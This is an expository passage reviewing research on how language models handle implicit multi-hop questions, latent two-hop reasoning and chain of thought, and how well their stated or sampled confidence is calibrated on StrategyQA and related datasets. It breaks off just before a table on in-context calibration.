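Katz, Geva and Berant (2022), in *Inferring Implicit Relations in Complex Questions with Language Models*, measured the choice of strategy separately from the answer. Like the Aristotle question, one of their examples, "Did Linnaeus edit Darwin's draft of Origin of Species?", requires a comparison of dates that it doesn't mention. Katz and colleagues call the missing item, such as the book's year of publication, an implicit relation. They write it as a pair, ⟨Origin of Species, year of publication⟩. The concept in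 the first half must come from the question, and the model has to supply the second half. Each lookup step gets one pair. Logical steps, such as comparing two dates, get none, so the pairs don't record what a model would do with the facts it looks up.

The IMPLICITRELATIONS dataset has 615 questions and statements. Of these, 201 come from StrategyQA; 205 from CREAK, a set of true/false statements about real people and things; and 209 from CommonsenseQA 2.0, which mostly tests general common sense. The StrategyQA questions average 1.9 pairs each. The others average 1.2, so most of them leave only one lookup unstated.

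Fifteen crowd workers wrote the pairs, with three working on each StrategyQA question and five on each of the others. Katz and colleagues checked every item by hand. In a sample of 20 StrategyQA questions, the workers gave the same relations, or ones that differed only in wording, for 85%. For CREAK the figure was 65%, and the rest reflected different ways of reaching the answer. But the StrategyQA workers were given each question's decomposition and facts, so they were copying out an existing plan. Their agreement shows that people can annotate the relations reliably, but it doesn't show that each question has only one sensible strategy.

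The main model was text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). It was given 16 worked examples and had to list the pairs for a new question. Software compared the meaning of its phrases with the annotators' and calculated the share of the annotators' relations that the model had found. This was 53% for StrategyQA, 54% for CREAK and 59% for CommonsenseQA 2.0. When the model was given only the concepts instead of the whole question, the shares fell to 32%, 33% and 19%, so it was not just guessing the usual property of each concept. The software was slightly strict. When the researchers scored 50 StrategyQA questions by hand, the figure was 60%.

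The errors look like the lifeboat plan. These examples come from the paper's appendix:

| Question or statement | Annotators' relations | GPT-3's relations |
|---|---|---|
| Could Eric Clapton's children play a regulation game of basketball among themselves? | number of children; number of players | the same |
| Is the most expensive color in the world Blue? | cost of pigment, for both | color, for both |
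| The local chamber music company hired a Harp seal to join the group. | musical ability | natural habitat |
| Is it true that a hospital is capable of treating Dutch Elm disease? | organism the disease attacks; species treated | type of diseases treated |

The harp seal's habitat is a perfectly good fact about seals, and it has no bearing on whether one could play in an ensemble.

Increasing the size of the original GPT-3 models brought little improvement beyond 6.7 billion parameters. On StrategyQA questions, these models found 21% of the relations at 350 million parameters, 37% at 1.3 billion, 42% at 6.7 billion and 43% at 175 billion. The newer text-davinci-002, also with 175 billion parameters, found 52% on the same questions. Its different training therefore raised the score more than the 26-fold increase from 6.7 billion to 175 billion parameters did.

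Katz and colleagues then had the model answer the questions with no relations, with relations it had listed itself, or with the annotators' relations. On StrategyQA, neither set of relations made a significant difference. On CommonsenseQA 2.0, accuracy rose by 4.5 points when the model listed its own relations but not when it received the annotators', which is odd if better relations caused the gain. Finding the right relations also had almost no correlation with answering correctly (0.03 on StrategyQA, where 1 is perfect).

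They conclude that planning is not the only difficulty, and that the trouble may lie in retrieving the facts and reasoning over them. I would trust the experiment with the annotators' relations more than the correlation. A model with a useless plan still gets about half of yes/no questions right, which weakens any correlation between plan and answer. Each test set had only 100 questions, so the experiment could have missed a gain of a few points, but it is unlikely to have missed the large gain that a correct plan should bring if planning is the main obstacle.

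The experiment also required the model to answer immediately after "year of death" and "year of creation", so it had to recall and compare the years without writing them down.

### What writing the steps changes

A chain of thought provides that room. Asked whether the 40th president of the United States forwarded lolcats to his friends, a model might write that the president was Ronald Reagan, that he died in 2004, that lolcats became popular later, and that the answer is no. Each sentence becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next one. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, write the probability of a whole response as a product:

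$$p(r_1,\dots,r_n,y \mid x) = p(r_1 \mid x)\; p(r_2 \mid x, r_1)\cdots p(r_n \mid x, r_1,\dots,r_{n-1})\; p(y \mid x, r_1,\dots,r_n)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $r_1$ to $r_n$ are the written steps and $y$ is the answer. The equation holds for any text, and it shows how the written steps divide the prediction into smaller ones. The model can predict "2004" from "Reagan died in", which is much easier than predicting "no" directly from a question about lolcats.

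For an implicit question, the early steps must also establish a strategy. If that strategy is wrong, the answer can be wrong even when every later factor in the product is close to 1.

Early results on StrategyQA were mixed. Katz and colleagues cite experiments in which worked explanations did not improve accuracy for GPT-3 or LaMDA, a Google model. They did improve accuracy for PaLM, a later Google model with 540 billion parameters. This fits the finding that a plan alone did not help GPT-3, since writing down a lookup is useful only if the model can carry it out. PaLM differed from the other models in more than size, so the comparison doesn't show that size was the reason.

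Writing out the steps lets errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets five steps in a row right only 77% of the time. Li and colleagues studied this with four small open models on seven tasks, such as multiplying long numbers and counting objects, in which they could add steps without changing the method. These tasks are therefore not implicit questions, but accuracy still fell sharply as the number of steps increased.

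Most errors were of a few kinds. In a puzzle with 50 successive actions, 78.6% of them came from recalling the wrong name. Li and colleagues could often restore the right prediction by switching off a single attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text. When they let software choose which head to switch off and when, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, rose by 6.8 percentage points over the seven tasks. When they also told the software exactly where the errors were, accuracy rose from 41.7% to 61.3%. So the model often had the right continuation available but produced a competing wrong one. Its predictions also tended to be more uncertain where it made these errors, so its confidence might help detect them.

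### Two lookups in a single pass

Models sometimes reason without writing out their steps, such as when a researcher asks for only "yes" or "no" and reads off the answer's probability, or when a user has switched written reasoning off.

Most research on unwritten reasoning uses explicit two-hop questions, often written as incomplete sentences, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where Stevie Wonder is the bridge entity. Because the wording reveals the strategy, a failure must come from recalling the facts or combining them, and researchers can rule out a recall failure by asking about each fact separately. With an implicit question, the model must also work out the strategy.

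A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, processes text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers, called the hidden state, at every position in the text. If the model writes nothing before its answer, it has to find Stevie Wonder and then his mother in one pass through the layers to produce the answer's first word.

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for both lookups in three sizes of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta. They built 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types, such as "mother of song's singer". For the first hop, they took the hidden state $\mathbf{x}^l$ at layer $l$, at the last word of "the singer of 'Superstition'", and converted it to word probabilities as if it were the final layer:

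$$\text{EntRec}^{l} = \log \text{softmax}\bigl(\text{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{x}^{l})\,W_U\bigr)_{e_2}$$

LayerNorm rescales the hidden state, $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the model's final state into word scores, and the subscript $e_2$ picks out the first token of the bridge entity's name. The score should be higher for "Superstition" than for "Thriller", which is by a different singer. If the model ignored the song, it would be higher half the time. At the best layer, it was higher in 71% of cases for the model with 7 billion parameters, 72% for 13 billion and 78% for 70 billion.

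For the second hop, the researchers nudged the hidden state in the direction that most increased this score. They then checked whether the model's prediction moved closer to its prediction for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did in 64%, 65% and 61% of cases, against 50% by chance, with no improvement in the largest model. Larger models got better at working out who was meant but not at using the result. Yang and colleagues suggest this may be why earlier researchers found that larger models did not close the gap between answering two single questions and answering the question that combines them.

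The results varied greatly by question type. Evidence for both hops together was strong in up to 12 of the 52 types, or 23%. Prompts whose intermediate step is a country, such as those asking for the national anthem of the country with a given capital, were among the most consistent. According to the abstract, the strong types used the two-hop route in more than 80% of prompts, but the researchers' threshold for both hops together was 64%, the square of 80%. They also measured the direction of small changes inside the network, not whether the answers were right.

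Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, focused on failures in six open models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. From 82,020 two-hop prompts, they selected cases in which a model answered both single questions correctly but the combined question wrongly. To see what a hidden state contained, they inserted it into a different prompt that led the model to describe its contents. If the model began to describe John Lennon, they concluded that the state for "the performer of Imagine" had come to represent him.

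When LLaMA 2 7B answered correctly, the bridge entity, such as John Lennon, first appeared around layer 9 of 32 on average, and the final answer around layer 16. The bridge entity also appeared in 41% to 78% of failures, depending on the model, but generally later than in successes. In LLaMA 3 8B, it first appeared at layer 12 on average in failures and layer 9 in successes.

This suggested that the model may fail because it identifies Lennon too late, after the layers that store the fact about his wife have already run. Biran and colleagues tested this by taking a hidden state from a later layer, feeding it back into an earlier one and letting the model continue. This corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures.

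The figure overstates how many failures the method could correct in practice, because it counts a failure as corrected if any combination of layers gave the right answer. A model with 32 layers has hundreds of combinations, and someone who didn't know the answer couldn't tell which one to trust. Biran and colleagues say the method isn't practical for answering questions. But it does show that many of these models had the information they needed and ran out of layers in which to use it. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether hops follow the order of the layers in this way.

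### Why the order of the layers is not the whole explanation

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained models on invented facts, which could not have appeared in their earlier training data. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question asks for the city where Russ's spouse was born. There were 693 such chains. For 450 of them, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could learn the task. For the other 243, it included only the single facts, and the models were tested on the two-hop question.

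Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the single facts in training and did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write out the steps. Without written steps, all four performed at chance.

Balesni and colleagues then tried to force Llama 3 8B to store the facts in the right order across its layers. They trained only the lower layers on the marriages and only the layers above them on the birthplaces, but the model still performed at chance. They argue that if order were the only problem, even a model trained without this restriction should succeed about half of the time, because about half of the facts would be in the right order by luck. Rewarding the model during training for representing the spouse internally also failed.

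They guess that the model learns "Hay" in two unconnected roles. Learning about Russ's marriage teaches it to produce "Hay" as an output, while learning about Hay's birthplace teaches it to respond to "Hay" as an input. Nothing in the training teaches it to use that output as an input.

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found evidence for something close to this in a small eight-layer transformer trained from scratch on invented symbols. The training data included every individual fact, but two-hop questions about only some of them. The model later answered new two-hop questions if the second fact had already been the second hop of a training question. If it had seen the second fact only on its own, it failed, however long it was trained.

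The model fails because its upper layers are never trained to look up a fact from an internal representation, which a second hop requires. When the model answers a single-hop question, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only pass it on to the output. Zhang and colleagues checked this by using a linear formula to predict the final state from the state at layer 5, which worked almost perfectly for single-hop questions and much less well for two-hop questions. When they ran the same layers twice, feeding the output of the first pass into the second, the model succeeded on all the kinds of question it had failed.

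A chain of thought has a similar effect. Once the model has written "Hay", the name passes through the early layers as ordinary input, and those layers have learned to look facts up. Back-patching, repeated layers and written steps all help, and they all send a late result back to an early layer. I think this is the best reason to believe that models have trouble combining facts rather than storing them.

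Balesni and colleagues got a clearly positive result in one experiment, where they taught Llama 3 8B only the first of two facts and relied on it to know the second already. For example, they taught it that an invented person's favorite programming language is Scala, but not that Martin Odersky created Scala. Over 17 sets of invented facts, the model correctly answered more than 99% of questions about the new facts and about 65% of those about the old ones. It also answered about 20% of the questions that combined the two, without writing out any reasoning. That is well above chance, which shows that a model can do two-hop reasoning without writing it out, but it is less than a third of the roughly 64% that a model with the same knowledge would score if it always combined its facts correctly.

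They were surprised that one old fact made such a difference and did not determine why. Zhang and colleagues' result may explain it. Ordinary text mentions Scala in many indirect ways, so a model may already have learned to use facts about Scala as a second hop. It had no chance to learn this for Hay.

### When association gives the right answer

The answer to "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" is the United States, because she was born in 1984 and that year's Games were in Los Angeles. But a model could also answer correctly without using her birth year, because she is American and her name often appears near the name of the country.

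Facts that occur together in training text create such shortcuts, and researchers can't easily exclude them. Biran and colleagues deleted parts of each question to see whether the model still gave the answer. If it completed "The spouse of Imagine is" with Yoko Ono, they dropped the question for that model. This removed 10% to 14% of the prompts, depending on the model. The filter catches the strongest associations but can miss those that need the full wording. A stricter test would keep only questions whose first and last items never appear together in the training text, but Balesni and colleagues note that searching that much text is notoriously difficult. They cite evidence that memorized answers explain much, but not all, of models' success on real two-hop questions without written steps.

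Their experiment with invented facts shows how easily this can happen. When they put the marriage and the birthplace in the same training document, Llama 3 8B began to answer two-hop questions without writing the steps. They count this as successful reasoning, but they explain it by saying that the shared document makes "Russ" directly predictive of "Showing". A model that goes straight from one to the other has skipped the spouse, which is the same kind of shortcut as the Johansson one. Placing the facts together in the prompt also worked. A shortcut is less likely in that case, because the model had not been trained on those facts and had to pick them out from ten unrelated chains.

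Implicit questions, including the one about Aristotle's laptop, are open to the same objection.

### Current models with the written reasoning switched off

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in newer models than those in the 2024 experiments. They tested 15 open models with up to 2.8 trillion parameters and reported in most detail on three large ones, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron. They switched off the models' written reasoning. Their questions, such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?", follow chains of one to six facts from Wikidata, a public database, with 200 chains of each length. When a model had to rely on memory, they scored it only on chains for which it had correctly answered a separate question about each fact.

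The three models answered 37% to 64% of two-hop questions correctly from memory. None exceeded 12% on questions with four or more hops, and at six hops they scored between 2% and 6%. The models had just shown that they knew the facts, so all of their misses came from failing to combine them.

The result was very different when Detkov and colleagues put the facts in the prompt. They used invented names for everything, so the models could not answer from memory, and mixed in 16 other chains as decoys. All three models answered every two-hop question and at least 94% of the three-hop questions correctly. Kimi was the best of them on long chains, but its accuracy fell from 99% at three hops to 81% at four, 58% at five and 29% at six.

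When the prompt gave the facts under their real names, accuracy at six hops was between 36% and 71%, far above either source alone. The models may have combined the prompt with their memory, as Detkov and colleagues suggest, but they may also have used associations between the real names. The researchers excluded chains in which two non-neighboring items had a direct link in Wikidata, but two names can appear together in many articles without such a link. These associations may also have raised the 37% to 64% accuracy from memory, so that result is more likely to overstate the models' ability to combine facts than to understate it.

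Two hops can be hard even when the prompt contains all the necessary information. In another test, Detkov and colleagues listed the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points. The three models could name a direct neighbor of a given point at least 99% of the time, but could name a point exactly two connections away only 9% to 40% of the time. This test requires more than composing two facts, because a model has to choose among several paths, rather than follow the single path in a chain of Wikidata facts, and make sure that the point it reaches isn't also a direct neighbor.

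Smaller models can fail on much simpler problems. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a prompt that gives three people's birth years, says that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three, and asks for the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time. None of the models the researchers trained reliably did better, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of text, and neither different wordings nor different network architectures solved the problem. Models such as Kimi pass tests of this kind, so the ability does develop, though later than one would expect for such a simple task.

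### Why confidence in the facts is not enough

These results make it possible to say what a confidence score for a multi-step answer has to cover. There are two ways to be right:

$$P(\text{right}) = P(\text{facts known})\,P(\text{combined} \mid \text{facts known}) + P(\text{right some other way})$$

A model can be well calibrated about each fact and still poorly calibrated about whether it can combine them correctly. The *ImplicitHop* test from memory was designed so that the models knew every fact. A model that gave its two-hop answers the same 100% confidence as the facts would have been right 37% to 64% of the time, which is an expected calibration error of 0.36 to 0.63. With four or more hops, the error would have been at least 0.88. Multiplying the model's confidence in the separate facts would not reduce the error, because the product would still be 1. These calibration errors are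 hypothetical, since Detkov and colleagues measured the models' accuracy but not their confidence.

For implicit questions, the choice of strategy adds another factor.

The last term in the equation covers cases where a model is right some other way, such as by answering the Olympics question from Johansson's nationality. High confidence in that correct answer improves the model's calibration score. But Emma Stone is also American, and she was born in 1988, when the Games were in Seoul. The same association would lead the model to answer the United States again, this time wrongly, and nothing in the association would make it less confident.

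## The first confidence tests on implicit questions, 2023 to 2024

In 2023, researchers began to test whether language models' confidence matched their accuracy on StrategyQA. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested five models on eight question sets. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4; Meta's 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2; and Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter model fine-tuned from the first LLaMA. Newer models have since replaced all five, so the results show how models of that time behaved.

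Xiong and colleagues wanted methods that did not need token probabilities, so they measured the confidence that models stated. They took their StrategyQA questions from BIG-bench, a large shared collection of tests for language models. Kadavath and colleagues had already found that their models were less well calibrated in BIG-bench's default format, which requires the model to write out its chosen option in full, than when they only had to write a letter. Xiong and colleagues asked for the letter. The format may also have mattered less in their study, because the earlier result came from token probabilities rather than stated confidence.

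### Five ways to ask for a number

The plain prompt told the model to give its answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, with no explanation. The chain-of-thought prompt had it analyze the question step by step first.

Self-probing used two separate chat sessions. In the first, the model answered the question. In the second, it received the question and that answer, and estimated how likely the answer was to be correct. The idea came from the observation that people often find it easier to spot mistakes in someone else's answer than in their own.

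The multi-step prompt had the model break the problem into steps and state a confidence $C_i$ in each. The researchers then multiplied these numbers to get the confidence in the answer:

$$C_{\text{multi-step}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} C_i$$

The last prompt, top-K, came from Tian and colleagues. It had the model give its K best guesses and a probability for each, and was meant to make the model account for the chance that its first answer was wrong.

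The five models got these scores on StrategyQA with the plain prompt. ECE and AUROC are both multiplied by 100, so an ECE of 41.8 means an average gap of 41.8 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, and an AUROC of 50 is no better than chance.

| Model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 41.8 | 49.3 |
| Vicuna | 42.5 | 50.9 |
| LLaMA 2 | 26.2 | 56.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 26.0 | 52.8 |
| GPT-4 | 16.1 | 55.3 |

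On StrategyQA, GPT-4's ECE was well under half of GPT-3's, but no model did much better than chance at giving its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones, and GPT-4 was not the best at this. StrategyQA gave GPT-4 its second-lowest AUROC of any set, above only a set about counting objects, but one of its better ECEs. The pattern was reversed on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The plain prompt left GPT-4 no room to work out the answer there, and its ECE was 31.0, but its AUROC was 81.0.

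A second measure also shows that GPT-3.5's confidence scores did little to identify its wrong answers on StrategyQA. Xiong and colleagues used the area under a precision-recall curve to measure how well low confidence predicted errors. An uninformative confidence score would have an area equal to the model's error rate. GPT-3.5 answered 34.2% of the questions wrongly, and its confidence scores had an area of 35.7%.

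### Why calibration improved when error detection didn't

The models' stated confidence was mostly between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five, whether or not the answer was right. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the models were imitating the way people talk about confidence.

When a model's confidence hardly varies, its ECE is roughly its average confidence minus its accuracy. A model that always gives 90% confidence has an ECE of 30 if it gets 60% of the questions right, and an ECE of 15 if it gets 75% right. Its calibration improves only because it answers more questions correctly. Its confidence still doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, so its AUROC is 50 in both cases. On GSM8K with the chain-of-thought prompt, for example, GPT-4 gave 100% confidence for every answer and got 93.6% of them right, so its ECE was only 6.4.

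Xiong and colleagues argue that better prompts reduced ECE mainly in this way, by raising accuracy. For GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, the figures support them. Writing out the steps raised its accuracy from 28% to 80.3% and cut its ECE from 66 to 10, while its AUROC fell from 65 to 55. On StrategyQA, the explanation works less well:

| Prompt (GPT-3.5, StrategyQA) | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
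| Plain | 65.8% | 26.0 | 52.8 |
| Chain of thought | 67.9% | 22.0 | 59.8 |
| Multi-step | 68.7% | 17 | 59 |
| Top-K | 61.3% | 14.0 | 61.3 |

Accuracy barely rose with the second and third prompts and fell with top-K, so most of the improvement in ECE must have come from lower confidence. ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the model's average confidence can have been no higher than its accuracy plus ECE. That upper limit is about 92% for the plain prompt, 86% for multi-step and 75% for top-K.

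The last two prompts tend to lower confidence whatever the question. One multiplies several numbers below 1, which always gives a smaller number. With top-K, the second guess on a yes/no question has to be the other answer, and any probability the model gives it should lower the probability of the first. A model that is overconfident on nearly every question benefits from a general reduction, even if its confidence falls no more on wrong answers than on right ones.

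The rise in AUROC from 52.8 to about 60 suggests that GPT-3.5's confidence scores separated its correct answers from its errors slightly better once it had written something down. But a person checking its least confident answers first would have found errors only a little faster than by checking at random.

No prompt was best on every set. Top-K did best overall on GPT-3.5, while self-probing most consistently outperformed the plain prompt on GPT-4. Telling the model that it was "a confident GPT" or "a cautious GPT" made almost no difference.

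### Asking the same question five times

Xiong and colleagues also tested answer agreement. They collected five answers per question by repeating the same prompt with some randomness in the output, rewording the question, or adding a misleading hint. The hints ranged from "I vaguely remember the answer is" to "Wikipedia claims that the answer is", each followed by a randomly chosen answer. The researchers reasoned that a person who is sure of something tends to stick to it when someone suggests otherwise.

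The benefit for GPT-3.5 depended greatly on the question set. These are the AUROCs for a single chain-of-thought answer with stated confidence, and for agreement among five such answers to the same prompt:

| Question set | One answer, stated confidence | Five answers, agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (math problems) | 54.8 | 92.7 |
| Business ethics | 56.0 | 79.0 |
| Professional law | 52.2 | 65.6 |
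| Working out dates | 57.4 | 66.8 |
| StrategyQA | 59.8 | 60.8 |

On GSM8K, agreement turned a nearly useless confidence score into a very good one. On StrategyQA, it raised AUROC by only one point, and ECE worsened slightly, from 22.0 to 23.3. Rewording the question gave an AUROC of 61.3, and misleading hints gave 61.5. A single top-K answer also reached 61.3, with a fifth as many queries.

A likely explanation, which this experiment did not test directly, is that different mistakes on a yes/no question lead to the same wrong answer. Xiong and colleagues assume that correct answers tend to repeat and incorrect ones to vary. That is reasonable for a math problem, where an addition error and a misread sentence give different wrong numbers. But a yes/no question has only one wrong answer. Asked whether Aristotle used a laptop, one sample might reason that he wrote a great deal and another that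 scholars rely on laptops, and both would answer "yes". Counting the answers would then show perfect agreement, even though the samples made different mistakes.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a model gives the wrong answer to a certain yes/no question 80% of the time, and that its samples are independent. The probability that at least three of five samples are wrong is

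$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(0.8)^k(0.2)^{5-k} = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 \approx 0.94.$$

If a model answers a question wrongly 80% of the time, the wrong answer wins a five-sample vote about 94% of the time, and wins unanimously about a third of the time. A question the model answers correctly 80% of the time has the same chances of a 3–2, 4–1 or 5–0 vote, so the vote can't distinguish the two questions.

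Suppose instead that the model is answering a math problem and is again wrong 80% of the time, but its errors are spread evenly over ten different numbers. Each wrong number then appears in 8% of samples, and the chance that any of them gets three or more of the five votes is less than 5%. The votes are usually scattered, which is a useful warning that the answer may be wrong.

The same reasoning applies to a whole set of yes/no questions. If a model leans toward the right answer on 68% of them and the wrong one on the rest, and always gives the answer it leans toward with 80% probability, its majority answers are right 66% of the time. The AUROC of agreement among five samples is then only 53. GPT-3.5's 60.8 is somewhat better, as expected if its answers varied a little more on the questions it got wrong. More samples would not solve the problem, since they only measure more precisely how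 strongly the model leans.

The largest and smallest gains in the table above support this explanation. GSM8K, which allows any number as an answer, gained the most, and StrategyQA, which allows two answers, gained the least. But the number of possible answers can't be the only factor. Agreement reached only 65.6 on the law questions, which are multiple choice with more than two options. When GPT-4 answered with the top-K prompt, agreement worked worse on business ethics (AUROC 56.3) than on StrategyQA (65.4). A model can repeatedly choose the same wrong option even when it has several.

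### Combining the votes with stated confidence

Agreement treats a hesitant answer and a confident one as equal votes. Xiong and colleagues therefore tried weighting each vote by the confidence $C_i$ that the model stated with it:

$$C_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[\hat{Y}_i = \tilde{Y}]\;C_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{M}C_i}$$

Here $M$ is the number of samples, $\hat{Y}_i$ is the answer in sample $i$, and $\tilde{Y}$ is the answer being scored. If three samples answer yes at 90% and two answer no at 60%, plain agreement gives "yes" a confidence of 60%. The weighted score is 270/390, or about 69%.

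For GPT-3.5 on StrategyQA, weighting the votes by stated confidence raised AUROC from 60.8 to 66.2 and cut ECE from 23.3 to 15.9. On GSM8K, AUROC barely changed, from 92.7 to 92.5. Xiong and colleagues point out that agreement among five samples can take only a few values. On a yes/no question, the winning answer can have only 60%, 80% or 100% of the votes, so many right and wrong answers are tied, and stated confidence can separate some of them.

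But when all five samples agree, the top and bottom of the formula's fraction are equal, so the score is 100% even if the model stated only 55% confidence each time. This is a weakness for implicit questions, because a model that misses the same step in every sample gets a confidence score of 100%.

The third method, which they call Pair-Rank, ignores the stated percentages and uses only the order of the guesses in top-K responses. It gives each possible answer a probability $P$ and assumes that the chance of answer $u$ appearing ahead of answer $v$ is

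$$\Pr(u \text{ ahead of } v) = \frac{P(u)}{P(u)+P(v)}.$$

It then searches for the probabilities that make the observed orders most likely. With five top-K responses per question, GPT-4 got these scores on StrategyQA:

| Method (GPT-4, StrategyQA) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 13.5 | 65.4 |
| Agreement weighted by stated confidence | 5.9 | 70.5 |
| Ranking of guesses | 3.5 | 62.1 |

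The ranking method's ECE of 3.5 is excellent, and far below the 16.1 that GPT-4 got with the plain prompt, but the method was the worst of the three at separating right answers from wrong ones. It is therefore a good choice for estimating how many answers are right, while weighted agreement is better for choosing which answers to check when there is time for only a few. Xiong and colleagues recommend the two methods for roughly these purposes.

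It is odd that ranking and agreement differ so much here, because on a question with two answers, the exact solution for ranking is the same as agreement among the first guesses. If "yes" comes first in $n$ of five responses and "no" in the others, the method has to maximize $n \log p + (5-n)\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of yes. The maximum is at $p = n/5$, the share of responses that put "yes" first. The researchers used gradient descent, which approaches the solution in small steps. The search may have begun near 50% and stopped early, leaving every confidence somewhat lower than the exact solution. That would reduce overconfidence without improving the ranking, which is the pattern in the table, but this is only a guess.

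### What token probabilities added

Xiong and colleagues also checked how much worse their confidence estimates were for using only the model's text. GPT-3 gave access to token probabilities, so they compared these with its stated confidence on the same answers. On StrategyQA with the top-K prompt, stated confidence had an AUROC of 50.3, and the probability of the answer token had an AUROC of 60.6. With the chain-of-thought prompt, the figures were 51.4 and 53.0.

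The probability of the answer was less informative after the model had written out its reasoning, perhaps because the reasoning largely settles the answer. Once a model has written that laptops existed in ancient Greece, "yes" is the natural next word. Its high probability indicates that it follows from the previous sentence, even though that sentence is false.

In the chain-of-thought results, using the probability of the whole response as the confidence gave an ECE of 67.56, almost identical to GPT-3's accuracy of 67.57%. The probability of a long text is the product of many numbers below 1, so it is nearly zero. Confidence was therefore near zero on every question, which made the gap between confidence and accuracy nearly equal to the accuracy.

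Correcting for length brought the ECE down to 6.8, the lowest for any of the methods with that prompt. The corrected probabilities happened to average close to GPT-3's accuracy on StrategyQA, but their AUROC was 52.1, so they were almost useless for finding its errors.

### Forty samples and three ways to count them

Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, took 40 samples per question instead of five. They tested eight models on nine question sets, including 2,290 StrategyQA questions, with five kinds of prompt. One asked for the answer alone, and the other four asked for reasoning first, in ordinary language, code or both.

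They compared three measures of how consistent the samples were. The first was answer agreement, $a$. The second was based on entropy, which measures how evenly the answers are spread. If $p_i$ is the share of samples that gave answer $i$, and there are $m$ different answers, the score is

$$\text{Ent} = 1 + \frac{1}{\log m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}p_i\log p_i.$$

The third was the gap between the shares of the most common and second most common answers. It is meant to catch cases where two answers are nearly tied and agreement alone can overstate confidence.

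On a yes/no question, however, these measures contain the same information. If the share for the winner is $a$, the share for the other answer is $1-a$. The distance between first and second is then $2a-1$, and the entropy score is also a function of $a$ that rises whenever $a$ does. All three put the questions in the same order and have the same AUROC, as long as every sample is a yes or a no. They differ only in scale:

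| Share of samples for the winning answer | Agreement | First–second distance | Entropy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.53 |

When the vote is close, the second and third measures give the winning answer a confidence below 0.5, the minimum for a coherent yes/no answer. That hurts a model whose agreement was about right and can help one that was far too confident. The Brier scores on StrategyQA, averaged over the five prompts, show both effects (lower is better). For stated confidence, the table uses the version in which the model chose a phrase such as "highly likely", which did better than the version in which it gave a percentage.

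| Model | Agreement | First–second distance | Entropy score | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.213 | 0.256 | 0.353 | 0.305 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.411 | 0.376 | 0.393 | 0.329 |
| GPT-4 | 0.205 | 0.207 | 0.230 | 0.195 |
| LLaMA 7B | 0.265 | 0.301 | 0.390 | – |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.241 | 0.285 | 0.383 | – |
| LLaMA 70B | 0.192 | 0.239 | 0.338 | – |

Codex was an OpenAI model for writing code, which the company withdrew in January 2024. It and the LLaMA models scored best when agreement was the measure of confidence. The other two measures improved GPT-3.5's score, but with every method in the study it did worse than the random guesser's 0.25. Its score of 0.411 with agreement is what a model would get if all 40 samples always agreed and it was wrong on 41% of the questions.

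Lyu and colleagues conclude that sampling gives better confidence scores than asking the model, and their averages over all nine datasets support this. For GPT-4, agreement among samples averaged 0.119 and the better form of stated confidence 0.154 (lower is better), compared with 0.221 and 0.271 for GPT-3.5. On StrategyQA, however, stated confidence scored better than all three sampling measures, by a small margin for GPT-4 and a larger one for GPT-3.5. This agrees with the earlier finding that five samples added almost nothing for GPT-3.5 on StrategyQA, even though the two teams used different prompts and scores.

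Sports Understanding, another set with two possible answers, complicates the explanation based on coinciding errors. It asks whether a sentence such as "LeBron James hit the turnaround jumper" is plausible. GPT-4 scored much better with agreement between sampled answers (0.031) than with stated phrases (0.160). But it must also have got most of the questions right. A wrong answer that wins a two-way vote adds at least 0.25 to the total, so an average of 0.031 means that no more than about 12% of its answers were wrong. Unanimous votes are a problem on StrategyQA because models were often consistently wrong there, but they do no harm when they are nearly always for the right answer.

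Lyu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on one dataset from each of four types of task. More samples improved the Brier score on three of the four, with most of the gain coming from the first three to five samples and little after 15 to 20. GPT-4 alone cost about $7,942 in the full experiment.

### How worked examples change the picture

Both teams varied how they obtained a confidence score, whereas *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) kept the score the same and varied the number of worked examples in the prompt. In-context learning means learning a task from such examples without further training. For StrategyQA, each example had a question, a few sentences of relevant facts and the answer, "True" or "False". The confidence score was the probability the model assigned to its answer token.

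They tested the first LLaMA models at three sizes, repeated each experiment ten times with different examples and averaged the results. The table gives ECE in hundredths, with accuracy in brackets:

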